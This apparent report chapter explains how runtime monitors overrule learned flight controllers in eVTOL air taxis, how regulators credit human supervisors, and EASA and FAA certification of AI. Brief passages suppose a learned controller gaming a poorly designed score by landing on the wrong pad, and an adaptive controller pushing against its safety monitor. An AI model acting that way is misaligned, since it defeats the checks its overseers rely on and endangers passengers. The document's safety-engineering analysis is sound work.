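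Supervising few aircraft can also reduce safety if it leaves people with almost nothing to do, because their attention fades. Wing's pilots rated their workload as low even with 76 drones. Supervising three aircraft instead of one might therefore keep a person more alert, if the extra work involves checking the aircraft. This argument is much weaker for ten passenger aircraft, because the supervisor could be handling an emergency on one when another needs help.

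## Automatic monitors that can overrule a learned controller

A person supervising several aircraft cannot catch a bad motor command during a hover, and a pilot on board would usually be too late, but another computer might be fast enough. Runtime assurance uses a simple program, which engineers can check thoroughly, to monitor one that is too complex to check that way. The simple program takes control before the aircraft crosses a limit. *GURU* traces the design to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. Vidal Franco and Neophytides recommend runtime monitoring and a deterministic fallback for AI in advanced air mobility.

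### How the monitor takes over

The software repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as more thrust from the left-hand motors.
2. The monitor uses a model of the aircraft to predict its height, speed and attitude if it follows the command until the next check.
3. The monitor predicts what would happen if the backup controller took over at that point.
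4. If the backup could still bring the aircraft to safety, the command goes to the motors. Otherwise the monitor discards it and the backup flies.

The monitor checks only what a command would make the aircraft do, so nobody has to understand why the neural network proposed it. The backup can also be much less capable than the learned controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this difference fundamental to the design. A backup that can only stop a descent and hold the aircraft level cannot complete a trip, but engineers can verify it.

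### The recoverable set

An aircraft can be within its limits and already beyond help. One metre above its lowest permitted height, an eVTOL that is descending quickly will cross the limit whatever the backup does. The monitor therefore has to keep the aircraft inside the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the backup can reach a lasting safe condition without crossing a limit on the way. Engineers write the condition as

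h(x) ≥ 0

where x is the aircraft's state (its height, speed, attitude and so on) and h is the margin left for the backup. If h is zero, the backup will only just succeed. If h is negative, it is too late to switch.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, calculate this margin by simulating the backup manoeuvre and taking the smallest distance to any limit during the recovery. They also require the recovery to end in a condition that the backup can maintain. For an eVTOL, a steady hover meets that requirement only until the battery runs low, so a complete backup also needs somewhere to land.

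The recoverable set depends on the backup as well as the aircraft, and a better backup makes it larger. Calculating the largest set is impractical for a detailed aircraft model because the computation grows steeply with the number of variables. A monitor that tests one backup will therefore sometimes intervene when a better manoeuvre could still recover the aircraft.

### Braking above a height limit

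Suppose an eVTOL is descending at 5 metres a second towards a height that it must not go below. The backup takes 0.5 seconds to react and can then brake at 2 metres per second squared. The height it needs is

d = vt + v² / 2a = 5 × 0.5 + 5² / (2 × 2) = 8.75 metres

where v is the descent speed, t the reaction time and a the braking. The aircraft descends 2.5 metres before the backup responds and 6.25 metres while it brakes. If H is the height above the limit, the margin is h = H − d, so the backup must take over at least 8.75 metres above the limit. A pilot who took 2.3 seconds to react, the average after a power loss in the Chinook simulator, would need 17.75 metres.

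The aircraft can still land under the same formula, because a slower descent takes less height to stop. This backup can stop a descent of 2 metres a second from 2 metres up. The monitor can therefore let the aircraft continue towards the pad as long as it keeps slowing down.

Wind, sensor errors and motor failures all change the answer. Slowing a descent at 2 metres per second squared takes thrust of about 1.2 times the aircraft's weight. Suppose this is the most its eight equal motors can produce together.

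| Conditions | Indicated height above the limit at which the backup must take over |
|---|---|
| As planned | 8.75 m |
| The altimeter reads 2 m too high | 10.75 m |
| A downdraught increases the descent to 6 m/s | 12 m |
| One motor fails | About 26 m |
| All three problems together | About 39 m |
| Two motors fail | No height is enough |

The motor failure matters most because braking uses only the thrust left over after supporting the weight. Losing an eighth of the total thrust removes about three-quarters of that surplus. After a second failure, the remaining motors cannot hold the aircraft up. The same would happen after one failure if the opposite motor had to slow down to keep the aircraft level.

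A monitor that assumes eight healthy motors would calculate a comfortable margin at 15 metres, even though the aircraft was already certain to cross the limit. A monitor therefore needs up-to-date information about the motors as well as the aircraft's height and speed.

### A fighter that overrules its pilot

The best service record for this kind of system comes from the F-16 fighter. Since late 2014 the US Air Force has used conventional software, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), to take control from pilots who are about to hit the ground. Lockheed Martin, in *Auto GCAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, which can happen when pilots lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrate too long on a target.

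A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot. Whitcomb and colleagues (2011) argued in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* that further large reductions in accidents would require a system that flies the aircraft out of danger and then returns control to the pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. At the last moment before a predicted collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity).

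The designers delayed the system's intervention so that it would not interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose. A Lockheed Martin test pilot told Aviation Today (2018) that an alert pilot would have to act at least 1.5 seconds before a crash to prevent it. If the pilot has done nothing by then, the system can treat the situation as an emergency.

By the end of testing in 2010, Auto GCAS had made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reports that the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in service, a count the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave when she announced that Israel would install it. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy will also fit the system to its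 Super Hornets and Growlers.

A count of rescues leaves out the cases in which the system failed to save someone. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction*, written more than eight years after installation, partly fills this gap by reporting that the F-16's death rate from such crashes had fallen to zero. This is strong evidence that a monitor with a simple, well-tested backup can prevent deaths when people cannot save themselves.

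It is weaker evidence for an eVTOL, which has to approach the ground on every flight. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) tested a version that NASA had tuned for light aeroplanes. In more than 60,000 simulated situations, it prevented 98.5% of the crashes. But on recorded data from more than 8,000 real flights, it would have intervened needlessly on over 30% of them, especially around airports. An air taxi spends much of its time close to its landing sites, so a version with the same settings would probably intervene needlessly even more often.

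### Recent flight tests and simulations

Singletary and colleagues tested a gentler kind of monitor, called Guardrails, on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Guardrails gradually mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

Far from a limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. As the margin h shrinks, λ rises towards 1. For example, if the backup is tuned to have a quarter of the control at a margin of 20 metres, it will have half at 10 metres and all of it at zero.

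The aircraft completed all 14 test points, in which pilots deliberately tried to break limits on height, position and g-force. The backup maneuver for the position limit was a level turn away from the boundary. The aircraft stayed above its minimum height and out of the forbidden airspace, but it exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g because its response was more complicated than the modeled one.

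The monitor did not stop the aircraft from losing speed rapidly in some tests. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and on the wing's angle to the air to prevent this. The model also ignored wind, which matters much more to a hovering eVTOL than to a fighter at 20,000 feet.

Guardrails supervised a human pilot in these tests. A pilot trying to break the rules is a reasonable substitute for a faulty learned controller, but a pilot can change a command only a few times a second. A learned inner control loop could send a new harmful command every cycle, so the monitor would have to keep up with that rate.

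Researchers have tested learned controllers with monitors mainly in simulation. In *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026), a safety filter checked commands from a drone controller that included a learned part. The filter changed commands only when they would have exceeded the drone's roll or pitch limits, and then as little as possible. Another mechanism kept the learned part from treating these changes as errors to correct. Without it, a controller that adapts in flight could keep increasing its commands to counteract the monitor.

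*Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) combines a learned aircraft controller with a conventional safety layer. The researchers ran 1,000 simulated flights from random starting speeds, angles and rotation rates. They call this an empirical check because it did not test errors in the aircraft model or disturbances such as gusts. Even 1,000 random trials without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of one in 330.

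*Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) is aimed more directly at air taxis and concerns the choice of path. Each candidate plan contains a desired path, a time to leave it, and a backup path that ends somewhere the aircraft can remain safe. The aircraft follows the desired path only while it has such a backup. This could limit a learned planner's mistakes, but it does not protect against a bad thrust command during transition. The fighter and drone results do not settle that problem either, because neither aircraft has to shift from wing lift to rotor lift.

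### Checking the aircraft, the conditions and the inputs

A monitor can check more than the aircraft's motion.

| What it checks | Example of a passed check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft's state | Height, speed and tilt leave room to recover | A steady approach to the wrong pad |
| The operational design domain | Visibility and wind are within the declared limits | A hazard that nobody declared |
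| The learned component's inputs | The camera picture resembles the training pictures | A familiar-looking picture of the wrong place |

A check on the aircraft's state works regardless of what caused the error, but it may act only when little time remains. Checks on the operating conditions or the camera image can act earlier, before the network has made a mistake. For example, when visibility drops below the approved minimum, there is reason to switch away from a network that may still be working well, because the developer's tests no longer provide evidence that it will keep doing so.

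According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's proposal distinguishes the operating domain of the whole system from the narrower design domain of its AI part. Regulators might, for example, approve an aircraft for visibility down to 500 metres but its camera-based landing system only down to 800 metres. At 600 metres, the monitor should disconnect the camera system while the aircraft continues on a radio beam.

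In the earlier example of two pads 40 metres apart, all three checks might pass because the aircraft is steady, the weather is acceptable, and the west pad looks like a pad. An input check might react to the glare over the east pad, but only if its designers had set it to. To catch this error reliably, the monitor would need an independent reference, such as a radio transmitter on the assigned pad.

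The state limits should also include battery charge. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a paper about cars, points out that monitors mostly look for immediate dangers such as collisions. Its framework also checks whether a command leaves enough of the remaining budget to finish the trip. An eVTOL hovering over a blocked pad may be at a safe height and speed, but it is using up the charge it needs to land elsewhere. In the earlier battery example, flying to the alternative pad and landing took about 17 kilowatt-hours, so a monitor should send the aircraft there before its charge falls below that.

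### Delegated oversight

Under EASA's Proposed Issue 03, an independent "operational oversight system" would carry out delegated oversight by emulating a watchful human, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. The system is meant to satisfy Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight.

Runtime assurance could do part of this job, and some of it better than a person. A monitor can react within a fraction of a second and check the last landing of the day as carefully as the first. But a watchful person notices things that nobody planned for. Someone watching the camera feed might see a mechanic walk towards the landing pad, while a monitor would respond only if its designers had equipped it to detect people there.

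Designers could use machine learning to help the overseer recognise mechanics, crowds and cranes, but the overseer would then be as hard to test as the software it supervises. It would be safer to let the learned overseer request only cautious actions, such as holding before the transition to hover, and leave the hard limits to a simple monitor.

People still exercise judgment under delegated oversight, but they do so before the flight, when they choose the monitor's limits and the backup controller. They have more time to think than a supervisor has in an emergency, but they have to foresee the emergency.

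A monitor that can overrule a controller must be independent of it. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern about shared failures is that identical copies of software contain the same fault. The established defence is to use different designs, because a second computer running the same program protects against hardware failure but repeats any mistake in the program.

### Bad sensors

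Even a monitor with entirely different software can fail if it uses the same sensors as the controller. Suppose the altimeter in the braking example reads 10 metres too high. When it shows 8.75 metres above the limit, the aircraft is already 1.25 metres below it. The learned controller and the monitor would both calculate that there was still time to brake.

Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory. A similar monitor on an air taxi could not avoid a new crane that was missing from its map. False readings can also make a monitor intervene when nothing is wrong, as they did when Qantas 72 pitched nose-down.

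A monitor with its own sensors can catch errors that come from the controller's sensors. If the controller estimates height from camera images and the monitor uses radar, glare will affect only the controller. When the two sensors disagree, a third can help identify which is wrong, provided it does not share a weakness with either. If the monitor still cannot tell which reading is right, it can choose an action that is safe under both, such as stopping the descent. This allows more time to resolve the disagreement, but hovering drains the battery.

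### Needless switching

A cautious designer could set the backup to take over at 39 metres on every approach, to cover the downdraught, the altimeter error and the failed motor together. The monitor would then interrupt every normal approach still descending at 5 metres a second at that height. Passengers might spend more time under the backup than under the learned controller. A better monitor would adjust its margin to the measured wind and motor condition, but it would need more sensors and more software to verify.

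Each needless switch has its own risks. For example, an aborted landing puts the aircraft back among other traffic and uses some of its battery reserve. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a "do no harm" rule for Auto GCAS, under which a recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or lead to uncontrollable flight.

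Rapid switching between the learned controller and the backup is another danger. If the backup returns control as soon as the margin is positive, the learned controller may immediately use up that margin again. Designers can require a larger margin for returning control than for taking it. Gradual mixing does not remove the problem. In the Guardrails tests, the aircraft bounced gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the height limits. A stronger backup would have reduced the bouncing but left the pilot with less control.

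People may also switch off a monitor that interrupts them too often. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS depended partly on whether it avoided needless interventions and flew recoveries much as a pilot would. Training that demonstrated its reliability also helped. Operators of aircraft with learned controllers could likewise lose patience with a monitor, because cancelled landings cost them money.

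### Transition without a way out

During transition, an eVTOL can in principle slow to a hover or speed up until the wing carries it, but a failure can make both impossible and leave the aircraft with no safe backup.

Suppose an eVTOL needs 40 metres a second to fly entirely on its wing, and a fault leaves its rotors able to carry only half its weight. It can no longer hover, so it has to accelerate. If it can gain 1.5 metres a second every second, a simple calculation of wing lift gives these results:

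| Speed when the fault occurs | Weight on the wing at that speed | Height lost before the descent stops |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 39% | About 3 m |
| 20 m/s | 25% | About 50 m |

At a height of 30 metres, the aircraft can recover from the fault if it is flying at 25 metres a second, but not at 20. At the lower speed, it would also need about 300 metres of clear air ahead. No monitor can switch quickly enough after the fault to save it, because the aircraft was already outside the recoverable set for that failure.

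The monitor therefore has to act before the aircraft enters such a state. It could keep the aircraft above 50 metres until it has slowed past the dangerous speeds, or keep it in cruise if a motor is running hot. But even after slowing, the aircraft cannot hover on half its lift, so the designer also has to make losing that much lift extremely unlikely, for example by dividing the motors among separate power supplies.

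Engineers are still mapping these limits. *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications* (2026) cites work towards protecting a NASA tiltwing eVTOL in transition. That work uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to compute the states from which the aircraft can stay within its limits. An eSTOL aircraft has a simpler set of states to map because it has no transition.

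### What to tell the person after a switch

A pilot who does not know that the backup is flying may work against it. During Auto GCAS's development, a pilot override of 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height, according to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. The first message should therefore state that the backup has control, what it is doing, and whether the pilot should leave the stick alone. "Backup flying: stopping descent, hands off" would be enough for the first few seconds.

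Once the aircraft is stable, the pilot or remote supervisor needs to know which limit or check caused the switch to the backup, which functions no longer work, and how long they have to choose a landing site. If the backup can only hover, the remaining time matters more than the reason for the switch. A supervisor with three aircraft also needs to know which one to deal with first.

The message should report measurements, not guessed causes. Garmin's Autoland announced that the King Air's pilot was incapacitated when, according to the operator, both pilots were fit to fly. "Camera and radar heights differ by 12 metres" is more useful than "camera failure" if the radar might be at fault.

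The person should also know whether the learned controller will take over again and what would trigger that. If no one knows why the switch happened, the learned controller should not retake control automatically, because the same image or gust could cause the same error. If several aircraft use the same neural network, their supervisors need to hear about the switch before those aircraft reach the same pad.

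Operators should record every switch, including needless ones. EASA suggests that regulators ask how an operator will detect declining performance and unexpected behaviour once an AI system is in use. A rise in switches at one landing site could reveal a problem with the network, the monitor or the site before it causes an accident.

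## How much safety a regulator can credit to the person

A regulator has to decide from calculations and tests whether an aircraft may carry passengers, because operators cannot count how often a backup takes over until the aircraft is in service. The manufacturer may ask for a safety credit for the person, which is a reduction in the calculated risk on the assumption that a pilot or supervisor will catch some of the machine's errors.

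### Severity, probability and rigour

Engineers begin a safety assessment by listing how each function of the aircraft could fail and how bad the result would be. They then work out what each system must achieve to keep those failures rare enough. EUROCAE (2026) published an updated worked example in May for aircraft that take off vertically, whose functions are unusually interconnected.

According to International Airport Review, EASA puts eVTOLs that carry paying passengers or fly over congested areas in Category Enhanced, the stricter of its two categories. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for small category VCA* (2024) collects the relevant requirements.

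| Severity | Example | Highest permitted rate per flight hour | Development level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | One of several displays goes blank | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Camera guidance drops out and the pilot has to fly the approach | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Weak thrust causes a hard landing that seriously injures a passenger | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | The aircraft goes out of control in the hover | 1 in a billion | A |

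The limit of one in a billion comes from airliners. Regulators started from about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those to aircraft systems. They then divided that tenth among roughly a hundred possible catastrophic failures, so the limit applies to each type of failure separately. In Category Enhanced, no single failure may cause a catastrophe either, however unlikely that failure is.

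The development level exists because nobody can calculate a failure rate for ordinary software. Tests can show roughly how often a motor bearing wears out, but a programming mistake produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions occur, and nobody knows the rate for a mistake that hasn't been found. Regulators instead ask how thoroughly the developer looked for mistakes. Under DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, a developer must meet 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A. Tests at level C must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

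The US limit is less settled. The FAA (2024) published a draft policy for powered-lift aircraft in June 2024, based on its "safety continuum", under which requirements vary with the kind of aircraft and its use. The draft limit for a catastrophic failure was one per 100 million flight hours, with development level B. Aerofugia's engineers use this figure, which is ten times the European limit. The Air Current reported that the FAA had postponed the final policy to mid-2026, leaving open how closely it would match EASA's. An eSTOL aircraft is an aeroplane, and US guidance accepts one catastrophic failure per 10 million or 100 million flight hours for many small conventional aeroplanes.

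### A pilot can change the severity class

Under established guidance for airliners, a manufacturer can count on the pilots to correct a failure if they can recognise it and respond without exceptional skill or strength and without being overloaded. Regulators have not considered it practical to calculate the probability of human error, so the analysis treats a response that meets these conditions as certain.

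The credit a regulator gives the pilot can greatly change what the software must achieve. Suppose an eVTOL's vision system steers towards the wrong pad, where a mechanic is working. With nobody to correct it, the error could be catastrophic, so it may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, and the software must meet design assurance level A. If the regulator accepts that a pilot will notice and cancel the approach, the same error might count as major. The limit would then be once in 100,000 flight hours, or 10,000 times as often, and level C would be enough.

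Boeing credited 737 MAX pilots with a safety role when it assumed they would respond correctly to MCAS within four seconds. Boeing could leave the software as it was because it assumed the crew would handle the software's failures.

### What a 99% catch rate is worth

Treating the person's reliability as a number gives a much less favourable answer. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 flight hours, and a person catches 99% of them. The rate of uncaught errors is

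1/100,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 1/10,000,000

or one in 10 million hours. If every uncaught error is catastrophic, that is still 100 times the European limit and ten times the draft US one. To meet the European limit, the person would have to miss no more than one error in 10,000. If the person caught only 59% of the errors, the share of unannounced events that students with a computer aid handled correctly in the 1999 experiment, the rate would be about one in 240,000 hours.

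Even 99% would be hard to reach, because all five conditions for a rescue have to hold and each would need a probability of about 99.8%. The person would also get almost no practice. A pilot who flies 500 hours a year would encounter such an error about once in 200 years, and a remote supervisor who watches three aircraft for 1,500 hours a year would encounter one about once in 22 years.

A 99% catch rate would also be hard to prove. A manufacturer could surprise pilots with the error in a simulator, but each pilot can be surprised only once. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 99%, about 300 pilots in a row would have to catch the error. If all 20 pilots in a test caught it, the result would show, with the same confidence, only that the rate is at least 86%. Showing 99.99% would take about 30,000 pilots.

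A regulator could reasonably accept less evidence for a familiar task, such as flying the approach by hand after the guidance visibly drops out, because pilots have done that for decades. They have no comparable record of noticing when a neural network has selected the wrong landing pad with high confidence.

### When the same data misleads the person and the machine

The calculation also assumes that the person is no more likely to be wrong when the machine is wrong than when it is right. This assumption fails if both rely on the same data, as when a remote supervisor's map shows the position calculated by the aircraft's faulty vision system.

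Let e be the rate of dangerous errors, b the share that come from data the person also relies on, and c the share of the other errors that the person catches. If the person catches none of the errors from shared data, the rate of uncaught errors is

e × [b + (1 − b)(1 − c)]

With e at one in 100,000 hours and c at 99%, even a small shared part takes away most of the benefit.

| Errors that come from shared data | Uncaught errors | Compared with the European limit |
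|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million hours | 100 times too many |
| 1% | 1 in 5 million hours | 200 times too many |
| 10% | 1 in 920,000 hours | About 1,100 times too many |

If 10% of errors come from shared data, a person who catches every error that independent data could reveal would still miss one error per million hours. More training or a more alert supervisor cannot lower that rate, but a camera at the landing site could.

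If one faulty sensor misleads both the software and the person, the design may also break the European rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. If it does, the manufacturer could not justify the design by arguing that the sensor rarely fails.

### Why tracing the code does not suffice

To assure conventional software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each line of code back to a requirement. They remove or explain any code that traces to no requirement, because it may do something nobody asked for.

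A neural network can pass this check whether or not it can recognise a landing pad. Its program mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and an engineer can trace every line of it to a requirement to do so. But recognising the pad depends on the network's trained numbers, which the engineer cannot trace to any requirement. The requirement is also hard to write, because an engineer can specify that the aircraft must find its assigned pad but cannot list every pattern of pixels that a pad might produce in rain, glare or shadow.

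EASA's approach is learning assurance, which adds evidence about how the software learned. Its first guidance covered only software that assists people (Aviation Today, 2021). Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA's process adds stages for training and checking the model, which turns the V into a W (*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026).

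### Evidence about data, conditions, generalisation and robustness

The developer first has to show where the data came from, that people labelled it correctly, and that it represents the flights the aircraft will make. Test pictures must be separate from training pictures. If both come from the same landing approach, the network may do well in the test because the pictures are nearly the same as those it was trained on.

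The data then has to cover the operational design domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA asks for evidence that this domain has no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into boxes and checking the data in each. If each condition is split into ten ranges, three conditions, such as visibility, height and sun angle, produce 1,000 boxes, and ten conditions produce 10 billion. A developer can leave out impossible combinations but would have to justify each omission. The boxes also leave out any condition that nobody listed.

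*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* calls these declared conditions a "proxy" for traceability. If developers cannot show which rule produced an answer, they can at least show that the system produced it under conditions they had tested.

Generalisation means performing well on inputs that were not in the training data. Suppose a network makes no mistakes on a million independent test pictures. At 95% confidence, its error rate could still be as high as three in a million. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces a million in 28 hours, so the network could be wrong as often as about once every nine hours. One bad picture among many good ones does little harm, because the software can compare it with the pictures before and after it. Glare that lasts throughout an approach is more dangerous. Hundreds of pictures from that approach amount to little more than one test, so the number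 of pictures can make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

Robustness means that small changes to the input, such as a slightly darker picture, do not produce a large change in the answer. Testers can try many such changes, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* points out that no finite set of tests can cover every possible input. For small networks, a mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range. A program called Reluplex proved ten properties of early collision-avoidance networks for ACAS Xu in this way. Those networks take only a handful of numbers as input, whereas a camera picture contains a million or more, which makes proof far harder. A robust network can also be consistently wrong, as it might be if it chose the west pad in every version of the picture.

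Learning assurance therefore does not produce a failure rate of one in a billion. According to the private summary, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system and aims to keep the uncertainty within known bounds. That aim is reasonable, but it makes the person's safety credit harder to calculate, because the error rate the person is supposed to reduce is uncertain.

### EASA's proposed rules

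EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act and should keep aviation as safe as it is now. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, in which AI assists people or works with them. It includes supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns without labels, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

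The rules were not yet in force in September 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA still had to respond to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. EASA had planned to issue it in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025).

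In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said it would limit the criticality of AI systems at first and would not let safety-related ones keep learning in service. A developer could still retrain a network on the ground and submit the new version as a controlled change. The ban would rule out a network that relearns how to fly after damage. It is less clear how it would apply to a design like Neural-Fly, which adjusts only a short list of weights in flight. The limit on criticality probably matters more for eVTOLs, because a learned inner control loop could cause a catastrophe by itself.

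Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper goes further than the proposed rules by adding Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a score, usually in a simulator. Developers commonly train flight controllers this way, but it needs different evidence because there are no labelled examples to check. The developer has to show that the simulator behaves like the aircraft and that the score rewards the right behaviour. If the simulator gets the rotors' wash over the wing wrong, a controller could score highly in it and still fail during transition in the real aircraft. If the score rewards a smooth landing without checking the location, the software may learn to land on the wrong pad.

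### Net safety benefit

Regulators have traditionally certified equipment by assessing what happens when it fails, without giving credit for accidents it prevents. Under the "net safety benefit" in Proposed Issue 03, an AI system that makes operations safer overall could qualify for a development level one step lower. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that a dedicated EASA board would judge each case. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or take the level below a set minimum.

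Suppose a collision warning prevents five accidents per million flights and causes one by distracting pilots. Requiring a higher level might make the warning too expensive to install, and the five accidents would happen, so a lower level could save lives. The argument is much weaker for software that replaces a pilot, because the comparison then depends on how many accidents the pilot would have prevented, which nobody knows well.

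The person's contribution must also count only once. If a regulator has already reclassified an error from catastrophic to major because a pilot will catch it, the manufacturer should not use the same catches to show a net benefit and lower the level again.

Proposed Issue 03 also provides for "shadow operations", in which the software runs on real flights without controlling anything. These could replace an assumed error rate with a measured one. But showing with 95% confidence that the software makes no more than one dangerous error per 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 hours without such an error. For a rate of one per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 2,000 hours a year would need 1,500 years. Shadow operations also cannot test how well a person in command of the aircraft would catch the software's errors, because nobody has to act on them.

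### The FAA and the joint standard

Unlike EASA, which has proposed a rule, the FAA set out its approach to AI in its 2024 roadmap. It plans to start with lower-risk uses, build on existing safety requirements and draw on industry standards.

FAA's *Type Certification—Powered-lift*, an advisory circular of July 2025, lists certification criteria for battery-powered aircraft with up to six passengers. The criteria state what a design must achieve, and the manufacturer proposes how to show it. If a design has an unusual feature that the criteria do not cover, which could include a learned flight controller, the FAA can add criteria after public comment. This lets the FAA adapt, but developers learn less in advance about the evidence they will need than they do from EASA's concept papers.

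The FAA also expects to require at least 300 hours of flight tests for function and reliability because these aircraft have little service history. Manufacturers may replace some of those hours with ground tests. Function and reliability tests are good at exposing frequent faults, but even 300 hours without a failure would support only a claim that the failure rate is below one per 100 hours.

SAE International, a US-based standards body, and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) cites the draft released for open consultation in 2025. The standard was still a draft in October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026). A common standard would let a developer use much of the same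 evidence for both regulators, but it would not settle how rare a catastrophic failure must be.

The FAA and EASA agreed in June 2026 to work on aligning their approvals of new technology and on bringing automated flight-deck systems into use sooner (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). Until they agree on the limits for catastrophic failures, an eVTOL that meets the draft US limit might have to have one-tenth as many to qualify in Europe.

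### The Wisk lawsuit

A regulator can rely on a development level only if the developer does the work it requires. In 2026 Briahna O'Neill, a former software manager at Wisk, sued the company in Santa Clara Superior Court in California. She alleges that Wisk reduced FAA-required software testing to meet a 2025 flight deadline and dismissed her weeks after her second internal safety report (Popa, 2026, *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit*).

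The former Wisk manager's concerns included the vehicle management system, which handles flight control and navigation on the Generation 6. Wisk declined to comment because of the litigation, and Boeing also declined (Walsh, 2026, *Former Wisk Manager Sues Over Alleged eVTOL Software Testing Issues*). Nobody has proved the claims in court.

An experimental aircraft can fly without passengers before its software has met every certification requirement. Whether any reduction in testing was improper therefore depends on which tests Wisk changed and what it relied on them to verify. Wisk has described its decision-making software as deterministic, so the dispute over testing is not evidence about machine learning in particular. But a remote supervisor could not make up for missing tests of flight control software, because an error in that software may leave only a second or two to respond.

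### Which checks deserve credit

A regulator has the strongest case for crediting people when they check the software's output before anyone depends on it. EASA argues that the effort spent on assurance should reflect how heavily people rely on the system. It gives the example of a software tool that may not need qualification because someone fully and independently verifies its output. A dispatcher who recalculates an eVTOL's energy use from a separate forecast comes close to this kind of verification. Requiring level A assurance for the planning software would add cost but little safety, and might delay a tool that finds better routes.

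Pilots may not accept that their presence justifies a lower standard. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them, told Halldale that people must keep sole authority over decisions and that AI must meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work. Applied strictly, this view would rule out most neural networks, including some that could warn pilots of traffic they have missed. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, had thought an AI traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026.

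The association is right that a regulator should give no safety credit for a person's presence alone. A pilot hovering at 30 metres cannot correct a learned controller that tips the aircraft over in two seconds, so the manufacturer should calculate that risk as if there were no pilot. The same pilot may deserve credit for being able to cancel an approach to the wrong pad from 500 metres away, if trials show that pilots who aren't expecting the error notice it by using independent information.

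A regulator can give safety credit to independent equipment more easily than to a person. Under existing guidelines, a manufacturer may protect against some catastrophic failures with two independent systems at level B instead of one at level A. Engineers can examine how the two systems might fail together and test each thousands of times.

A regulator has to calculate the credit separately for a remote supervisor who acts only on an alert. If the alert detects 90% of the dangerous errors and the supervisor handles 99% of those correctly, together they stop about 89%. A supervisor who handled every detected error correctly would raise that only to 90%, so most of the evidence for the credit has to come from tests of the alert.

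## Who is in command and who answers for an accident

Aviation law gives each flight a commander, who is usually the first person asked to explain an accident. If an error kills someone, the law may hold a remote supervisor responsible even if the regulator's safety assessment did not rely on that supervisor to catch such errors.

### The pilot in command

US rules define the pilot in command as the person with final authority and responsibility for the operation and safety of the flight. The pilot must hold the right ratings, and may break any flight rule to the extent that an emergency requires. The European definition quoted in *RPAS Pilot-in-Command* explicitly makes the pilot responsible for the crew, passengers and cargo as well as the aircraft.

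A commander does not have to pay constant attention. The captain of Air France 447 was resting when the airspeed readings failed. He was still in command because two qualified pilots were at the controls and could call him. A supervisor who waits for alerts is in a similar position, except that the monitoring software cannot send an alert about an error it has not detected.

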